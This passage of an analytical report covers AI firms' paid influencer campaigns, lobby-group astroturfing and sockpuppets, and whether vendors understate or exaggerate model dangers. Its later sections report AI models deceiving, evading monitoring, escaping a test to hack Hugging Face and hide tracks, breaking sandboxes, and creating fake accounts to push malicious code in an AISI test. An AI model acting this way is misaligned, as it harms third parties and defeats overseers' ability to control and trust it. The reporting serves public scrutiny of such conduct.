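
### What AI companies pay creators

CNBC reported in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, the largest sums on record. Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, credits the figure to "sources", but Plunkett, in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, quotes CNBC as citing one "person familiar with the deals who asked not to be named". At least one creator has probably received that much, but the other reported figures are far lower.

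| Sum | What it was for | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 to $600,000 | A partnership of several months with Microsoft or Google | One unnamed person |
| Up to $100,000 | One post in a shorter campaign for an AI brand | CNBC |
| About $30,000 | The usual size of Megan Lieu's biggest contracts, for any client | Lieu, whose largest sponsorship has been with Anthropic |
| $20,000 | Promoting AI image generators | Jack Lepiarz, who refused |

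Lepiarz has more than 7 million followers, yet he was offered at most a twentieth of the headline sum, possibly for much less work. He told CNBC that he would have refused a larger offer too, because he believes AI will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

Microsoft pays influencers to promote its chatbot, Copilot, which has few young users. Yusuf Mehdi, who runs the company's consumer marketing, told Fortune (2025) that Copilot was "a challenger brand". He hopes popular influencers will adopt it and recommend it to their followers. He said influencers already brought Microsoft a better return than traditional media, but he gave no figures, and neither he nor the influencers would disclose the fees.

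The best spending data comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and can therefore see what its customers buy. According to its *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands*, AI and software companies account for 28.2% of spending on creators, second only to consumer brands with 43%. Influencers take 2.4% of the marketing budgets of AI and software companies, compared with 1.5% across all businesses and about 0.4% in 2023. These percentages describe Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample of companies. The category also includes non-AI software companies, so AI's own share could be well below 28.2%.

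Even at 2.4%, creators receive a small part of the money. Shibu cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research company, that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025, up 126% from 2024. Most of that went to advertisements that people would not mistake for personal recommendations.

### What a count of labelled posts leaves out

OpenAI's publicly visible partnerships with influencers have grown quickly. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company HypeAuditor, reported earlier by Business Insider, that show 61 sponsored Instagram posts tagged as ChatGPT partnerships in June 2026, 122 in July and 141 in August. The creators cover fitness, travel, shopping, careers and parenting. One campaign showed a parent using ChatGPT to help children with mathematics,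 and The Shade Room, an account with more than 28 million followers, posted a sponsored word puzzle. A creator who had worked with OpenAI told Business Insider that her followers already used ChatGPT, so the aim now is to keep them from choosing a rival.

HypeAuditor counted only labelled posts, in which anyone who reads the caption can see the connection. The count therefore cannot show how many paid posts had no label. If creators made 200 paid posts about ChatGPT in each month of that summer, but labelled 61 in June and 141 in August, the count would more than double with no increase in promotion. OpenAI was also recruiting staff to manage creators on a large scale, so much of the rise is probably real. But researchers have estimated that most sponsored posts carry no label, and HypeAuditor's figures cover only two hashtags on one platform, so they omit ChatGPT videos on TikTok and Instagram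 posts marked only "#ad".

Gifts are harder to judge than fees. In August 2026 OpenAI invited creators to a luxury retreat in New York, with workshops, activities and presentations of its products. Some of the guests' followers attacked them over AI's environmental impact and questioned their independence from OpenAI. TechCrunch reported that at least one creator seemed to have taken down a video about the event. The followers who complained evidently knew OpenAI was the host, but someone who sees the same creator praise ChatGPT three months later may not know about the trip.

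### A lobby group's lifestyle videos

A label that reads only "ad" is less useful on a political message than on a product promotion. Viewers can guess who paid for a video that praises a chatbot, but the advertiser behind one that praises American leadership in AI could be a company, a trade association or a group trying to defeat a bill.

Leading the Future is a *super PAC*, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. It favours light national rules for AI in place of separate state laws. According to The Texas Tribune, it raised more than $50 million between its creation in August 2025 and the end of that year. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders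 of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. Leading the Future's sister non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

In spring 2026 the marketing agency SM4 tried to recruit influencers for Build American AI. It approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints much of her article. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, and an SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to mention China and why beating it mattered. Other creators confirmed they had received similar offers.

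Build American AI also supplied sample lines. One began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", mentioned the speaker's children and their personal data, and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The words "I just learned" present a scripted message as a personal discovery.

In early April, two mothers with Instagram followings posted videos about AI. Megan Linke explained how AI helped her stay organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told 412,000 followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs. Both marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI or answered WIRED's questions. The Tech Oversight Project calls these "undisclosed influencer ads", and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls the campaign secret. Both descriptions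 are a little too strong for these two posts, because viewers knew that somebody had paid, although they would probably have guessed that it was a company selling an organising app.

Build American AI's choice of creators also made the source of its messages harder to guess. Its briefing document described the first wave as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and outlined plans to approach left-leaning political commentators and business figures next. Their audiences have little reason to expect a message from a group whose parent had supported only Republicans, at least in Texas.

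The group's other advertising can mislead about its aims without containing a false statement. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* describes one advertisement with the demand that "Congress must act now" and another in support of a national standard. Apart from the privacy policy, the only reference to regulation that Transformer found on the group's website was in a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". A national standard can create a federal rule while canceling stricter state ones, but someone who saw only the advertisements could reasonably think Build American AI wants tougher rules.

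Election advertisements are more open about their sponsor, but most of those from AI-linked super PACs do not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, covers more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, an affiliate of Leading the Future praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, another affiliate praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune puts the cost of airing the Texas advertisement at about $372,000, which would have bought Build American AI 74 videos at the rate SM4 was offering. The Tribune also notes that the advertisement mentions technology only as an investment to "defeat China".

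### Whose money is it?

OpenAI denies any corporate tie to the two groups. It told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support to them", a statement quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. In a post on 1 June 2026, it added that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four separate entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He said later that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with the two men who run Leading the Future, which in turn paid for his group. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that the two men made every decision alone. OpenAI said that neither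 the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. It acknowledged that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up, but said he had no current involvement.

All of these statements except Leamer's may be literally true, and he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. A gift from OpenAI to Leading the Future should appear in the super PAC's public filings, whereas Build American AI has no such filings. The Brockmans' money could also have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future without either of them donating to it directly. Transformer points out that after OpenAI changed its positions on state laws, both groups moved closer to them. For example, Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill shortly after OpenAI did. But the bill had already passed, so the group may simply have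 accepted defeat.

Some critics of the super PAC Leading the Future call it "OpenAI's super PAC", which goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI's president helps to fund the group, and a senior OpenAI executive advised it at the start. Congressional offices may also conflate the group with OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

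### A paid imitation of AI's critics

The most serious confirmed case involves anonymous accounts on X rather than influencers. In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to the accounts. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear catastrophe from AI, and another, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them. Build American AI then admitted that an outside contractor was behind these sockpuppet accounts, according to Transformer.

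The account "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Another of its posts compared Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects. People close to the super PAC blamed such language for the attack. Readers who took the account for a real activist would have formed a false impression of AI's critics, which is worse than reading anonymous praise for a company.

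The admission shows who ran the accounts, but not that Build American AI ordered the violent posts or had read them. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the group's intent as proved, but nobody has published instructions to the contractor that would prove it. On 1 June, a few days before the admission, OpenAI said in a post that advocacy groups should not use *astroturfing*, or faking grassroots support.

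Leading the Future had given a similar explanation in April. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no such journalist and concluded that AI had generated the site's reporters and articles, some of which attacked critics of the AI industry. It linked the site to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC. Leading the Future said that a contractor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contract.

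Both explanations could be honest. A client that hires through contractors may not know what it has paid for, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish whether the client is responsible.

### Following the links

The Midas Project publishes Model Republic and campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it has a stake in finding misconduct. That is a reason to look at its methods, much as a vendor's stake is a reason to look at its harness. Its November 2026 investigation of more than 80 influencers on X used the links in their posts. A click on one of these links usually went through three stages:

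1. The influencer posted a shortened link to an article.
2. The link led first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried one code for the creator and another for the campaign.
3. That address forwarded the reader to the article almost at once, so the reader would notice nothing.

Click tracking is routine, but the site that publishes the article normally does it. Here an intermediary was counting how many readers each influencer sent.

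Model Republic argues that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company with mostly right-wing creators, was counting clicks on the links. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none named another source without also naming "urban_legend". In 2022, WIRED identified a web domain belonging to Urban Legend, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. In a 2023 version of its terms, the company promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. One singer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend's site.

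The links are strong evidence that the posts belonged to a system that Urban Legend ran to pay creators. They are somewhat weaker evidence that any particular person received money, because a creator whose post attracted no clicks may have earned nothing. That is presumably why Model Republic writes that the influencers were "likely" paid. The links don't show what the influencers believed, and some may have agreed with every article.

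The links don't identify the client either. Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI among more than 8,000 tracked posts, most of which concerned other subjects. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about chips and China. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, for instance by praising the sale of its H200 chips to China, but the buyer might have been Nvidia, an advocacy group, an investor, or a publisher that wanted readers. One influencer did disclose the buyer, by marking a post as an advertisement and mentioning Build American AI. The evidence linking another group, Innovation Council Action, to the campaigns includes promotion of articles by its senior policy adviser, which anyone could have paid for.

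Some of the articles were probably paid for too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Upward News, which sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article supporting the chip sales, and the first tracked link to it appeared within two and a half hours of publication. An influencer's followers could therefore click from one unlabelled advertisement to another. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the publications did not respond.

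Other outlets dropped the caution when they repeated the story. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, presented "likely paid" as fact, and the summary claimed that all of the 80 or more influencers had promoted chip exports to 14 million followers. The 80 were the total for every AI campaign. Model Republic partly invited the mistake with its own headline, which asked who had paid influencers to promote the chip sales.

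This method finds only people who use tracked links. It would have missed Linke and Madson, whose videos did not need a link, and any creator paid a flat fee. So 80 is a minimum for one company's network on X, and it cannot be compared with the number of paid creators in another camp.

An earlier Model Republic investigation, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), had less evidence. Within a short time in January 2026, more than a dozen conservative commentators attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, and several said that it would help China. Daily Caller News Foundation counted seven who claimed that the bill "strips Trump" of authority. Johnston wrote that the similarities "hint at" coordination. They don't support a much stronger conclusion, because commentators who follow one another often repeat the same phrases without being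 paid.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Similar wording is stronger evidence of coordination when the accounts using it appear to be fake. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppet accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly against limits on selling AI chips to China. They claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and an artist who drew in pencil. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong, which suggests that the accounts were using VPNs or proxies to hide their real locations.

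Dozens of the accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, within days after the press published allegations about his private life. Six said in nearly the same words that Huang had already ruled out sending the company's newest chips to China. Another account had once posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The accounts also backed one side in Sudan's civil war.

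One organisation very probably controls most of these accounts. A few of the 400 may belong to real people, such as nurse's aides who have opinions on chip exports, just as the search for fake stars on GitHub wrongly flagged some projects. The accounts promote unrelated causes, which suggests a business that works for whoever hires it, and Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed.

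Nobody has established who ordered the posts. Nvidia would benefit from weaker export controls, but so would its shareholders, companies that resell its chips and buyers in China. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried without success to identify their source. This implies that Nvidia did not order the posts, and nothing published so far contradicts that.

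The accounts may also have had little effect. They replied most often to the export-control advocate Chris McGuire, who received more than 100 replies from them in a year, or about two a week. They could have more influence on a congressional office that treats replies to its own posts as a sample of public opinion. Some of what they wrote was reasonable. Several objected that the allegations against Huang rested on anonymous sources, which is a point worth considering whoever makes it.

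### Funding on the side of stricter rules

Groups that want stricter regulation also pay creators. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns of human extinction, sponsors videos on popular YouTube channels to reach a larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that everything on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, *SciShow*, that drew 1.8 million views.

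ControlAI discusses these deals openly, and Green has acknowledged his. He said he wanted to show viewers a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The host of a sponsored video may doubt the sponsor's main message, so the video is not reliable evidence that he endorses it, even when the payment is public.

Other arrangements are less clear to an audience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for experienced creators, required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Eligible subjects included automation at work as well as catastrophe, and the Inquirer does not mention the fellowship supplying lines, as Build American AI did. But a follower who came for romance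 novels and suddenly saw several videos about AI would need to know about the fellowship to understand why. The Inquirer did not report whether the fellows told their followers about it.

Some AI safety donors also have financial interests in AI. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, both invested early in Anthropic. Leading the Future and its allies say that regulation would favour that company. Moskovitz's foundation declined to comment to the Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, itself included.

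Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the gift, but Public First Action, like Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The Texas Tribune notes that AI-linked super PACs hide their interests behind generic names. Both of its examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, favor more regulation. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on one Republican in a Texas primary.

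According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that relies on reporting by Transformer, at least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors. Anthropic had stipulated that its own $20 million gift could not be used to influence federal elections. This restriction limits Anthropic's part less than it seems to, because spending the gift on other work leaves more of the other donors' money free for elections. Public First Action is also a "dark money" group by the standard applied to Build American AI, although it lists accountability and transparency as its main concern in AI policy.

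Investigators have so far confirmed a network of false accounts on the industry's side but none on the other. Some of that difference may come from who has been looking, since the Midas Project, a critic of the industry, did much of the work. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wave of concern about AI, the project's founder collected more than 10,000 posts attacking the people giving the warnings (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). He traced many to accounts with ties to the industry or the White House, and others to commentators with no known ties. He also acknowledged that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings and wrote that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". Because Johnston picked the accounts for promoting the backlash, his collection cannot show which side is more coordinated.

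Urban Legend's tracked links led to three promoted articles that urged caution about AI, among about two dozen campaigns. Nobody has identified who paid for those three either.

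## Do companies understate or exaggerate the dangers of their models?

Campaigners for and against stricter AI rules disagree about how dangerous AI is, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it. These companies test their own models for hacking skill, deception and other hazards, and many publish the results at launch in a long document called a *system card*. Some critics think companies understate the danger in these results to win customers and avoid regulation. Others think companies exaggerate it, because a dangerous model sounds powerful and strict rules would burden smaller rivals.

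### Who makes each accusation

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state, accusing it of playing down ChatGPT's dangers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they argue OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, objected that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot does these things.

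Journalists often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their models. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, takes up this charge from Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that the industry has always made "wildly overwrought claims", many of them about how destructive its products could be. Phillips was responding to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too dangerous.

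OpenAI's Sam Altman accused his competitor Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing it to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the argument about smaller rivals in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit an established business. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and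 said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Altman sells a competing product, Sacks comes from venture capital, and Bird is an elected politician trying to win a lawsuit. Their accusations need testing as much as the vendors' claims do.

### What each accusation predicts

| What to look at | If vendors play danger down | If vendors talk danger up |
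|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | They find more danger than the vendor reported | They find less |
| When bad news comes out | After a leak, an accident or a lawsuit | At a product launch |
| Which dangers the vendor discusses | Few, and in mild terms | Those that make the model sound capable |
| What the vendor gives up | Little, because it denies the problem | Little, because the warning is advertising |

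A company can exaggerate some dangers of its models and understate others. Some dangers come from capabilities that customers want. A bank, for example, might pay for a model that can break into computer networks so that it can test its own defences. Other dangers come from a model doing its job badly, as when it lies to a user or encourages a teenager to commit suicide, and these make the product harder to sell. A vendor that cared only about sales would talk freely about its model's hacking ability and say little about these failures.

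Whether warnings help a company commercially also depends on the audience. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure business customers, engineers and investors but put off the general public. Airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertisements, she writes, because it made passengers think of crashes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure so far to deliver benefits such as cures for diseases. The airline comparison is limited, because an AI company may well benefit if its models seem able to hack, and airlines have no similar reason to seem dangerous.

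### Why a costly admission counts for more

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they can admit one that was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. The reasoning applies outside court too. A warning is good evidence to the extent that a vendor with a dangerous model is more likely to issue it than a vendor with a safe one:

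odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if safe)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. If warnings lose vendors customers, they might issue a public warning about 30% of dangerous models but only 2% of safe ones. A dangerous model is then 15 times as likely as a safe one to get a warning, so a warning should raise your estimate to 79%. Now suppose that warnings attract customers, and vendors still warn about 30% of dangerous models but also about 20% of safe ones. A dangerous model is then only 1.5 times as likely to get a warning, so the same warning should raise your estimate only to 27%.

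The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can draw such different conclusions from the same announcement. The sides disagree about how often a vendor would give the warning if it were false. That is hard to observe, though a reader can look at what the vendor lost by giving the warning and whether the danger it describes would attract customers.

### Mythos Preview and the bomb shelter

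Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview may have been excellent marketing, since the danger was the model's skill at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested that skill on two simulated networks built for practising attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the model solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI sells no models, so this is good evidence that the warning was largely true.

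In September 2026 Altman's own company, OpenAI, announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It initially released the model only to businesses, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Either OpenAI adopted the marketing that Altman had criticised, or restricting a skilled hacking model is a sensible precaution that the two competitors adopted independently. The AISI results make the second explanation more likely, but they don't rule out the first.

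Anthropic also described Mythos Preview in ways that could support accusations of either understating or exaggerating its dangers. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called the model its "best-aligned" to date, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its developers intend, but also said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. The explanation is reasonable, but either claim can still be quoted alone to sell the model or to lobby.

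Anthropic's risk report on the model did contain an error that made the model look safer. Anthropic (2026) published the report on 7 April and added a note three days later saying that its staff had tested the system for monitoring the model by attacking only one key component, not the whole system. Readers of the original text could have thought the protection was better tested than it was. Anthropic found the error and listed the correction itself, as an honest company would.

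### The Astra that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

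OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as fear marketing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Admitting that an assistant deceives its users also doesn't flatter the company the way a warning about hacking skill might, because deception makes the assistant less useful to customers.

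OpenAI's decision also counts against the charge of playing down danger, but less strongly. The company confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the admission may not have been voluntary. OpenAI also lost only some weeks of sales of one version. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and by November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Still, a company that cared only about appearances would not have given up those sales, since it could have released the model and left users to discover the problem.

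An earlier delay was less clearly voluntary. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the systems of the software-sharing company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. But the delay followed an accident involving another company, which OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

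OpenAI's safety overview for the launch of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as a "significant step forward" in alignment and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. It also warns that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring, but the headline mentions only the improvement.

### Fake accounts in a British test

The most detailed case has both a vendor's account and an independent one. In July 2026 AISI gave models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had left internet access on and some safety filters off to see what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

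AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

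A defender of Anthropic could blame the permissive setup, and AISI accepted part of that explanation. The Record quotes its advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" and its admission, against its own interest, that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. But the setup cannot be the whole explanation, because all the models faced the same exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), which leaves one run out of 79 for all the other models. Some of those models may have been too weak to try such an attack, so the gap may reflect differences in capability as well as character.

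Another excuse would be that Mythos 5 believed everyone involved was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by re-creating the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers work for AISI and found similar results in other companies' models, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

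Anthropic did not play down the incident, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). It published its assessment alongside AISI's, knowing that readers could compare the two, so it had little room to give a gentler account. This limits how much credit Anthropic deserves for its candour, and it is also a good argument for joint publication.

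Anthropic and AISI's one notable disagreement is about why newer models attacked less often in the re-created test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. The training explanation would help Anthropic sell the newer models. AISI (2026) found that those models said more often that they were being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

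Anthropic had described a separate set of accidents more mildly. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests run with an outside firm, Irregular. According to Forkast, Mythos 5 had put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems had downloaded it. Anthropic considered the accidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This was a reasonable argument, since a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet after they were told they had no access. It is also the more convenient explanation for a company that sells the model. Anthropic's announcement of the terms said it had agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

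Some observers wondered whether even the hacking of three organisations was publicity. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* links to an article on the disclosure headlined "Real worry or marketing?" The question is fair, because the incident did demonstrate the model's skill. But sceptics who would call any admission marketing cannot find out whether they are wrong.

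### A low rating for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

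A vendor playing down danger would publish a low rating, but so would an honest vendor with a safer model. A thirteenfold drop is too large to be noise, and California's law against false statements about catastrophic risk gives Anthropic a reason to be careful. But the evidence is weaker because Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models did. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that it makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test.

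The 3.1% figure is therefore good evidence of how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it suspects a test, but weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The rating could still be right. Anthropic's disclosure was against its commercial interest, so it deserves more weight than the rating.

### The price of seeming dangerous

If talk of danger is a sales technique, it can backfire badly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

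Sacks's theory implies that Anthropic wanted strict rules because others would bear the burden. In June the burden fell on Anthropic first, and OpenAI, its biggest rival, was less affected. This weakens the theory but does not refute it. A company can misjudge how a government will react, and licensing could still favour large companies over start-ups in the long run, because large companies can afford the lawyers. Anthropic also called for a global pause in AI development that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A pause would stop Anthropic's work but would also preserve the leading companies' advantage, so even that proposal does not clearly run against Anthropic's interest.

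The Pentagon's ban on Mythos, which it reaffirmed on 3 September, is harder to interpret. Semafor links the scrutiny of the model to its capabilities, but Gioino notes that Anthropic had also raised objections with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The ban may have more to do with that dispute than with anything the company said about danger.

### Harm to ordinary users

The attorneys general are suing over a kind of danger that doesn't help sell the product. Seven of the eight are Republicans, and they filed three weeks before an election, using an approach that had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter safeguards and parental controls. No court has tested the allegations yet. To show that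 OpenAI understated the danger, and not only that people were harmed, the states would need evidence of what its staff knew when they called the product safe.

The pattern so far fits the idea that vendors speak more readily about some dangers than others. OpenAI itself raised Astra's hacking skill at launch, while the public has learned of the harm to vulnerable users largely through lawsuits. But attorneys general sue under consumer protection laws, so they would probably concentrate on consumers whatever OpenAI had disclosed. They have also cited the danger of hacking in a complaint against the company, although critics consider talk of that danger good advertising. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts the hacking agents ahead of the harm to children.

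### Findings withheld or retold

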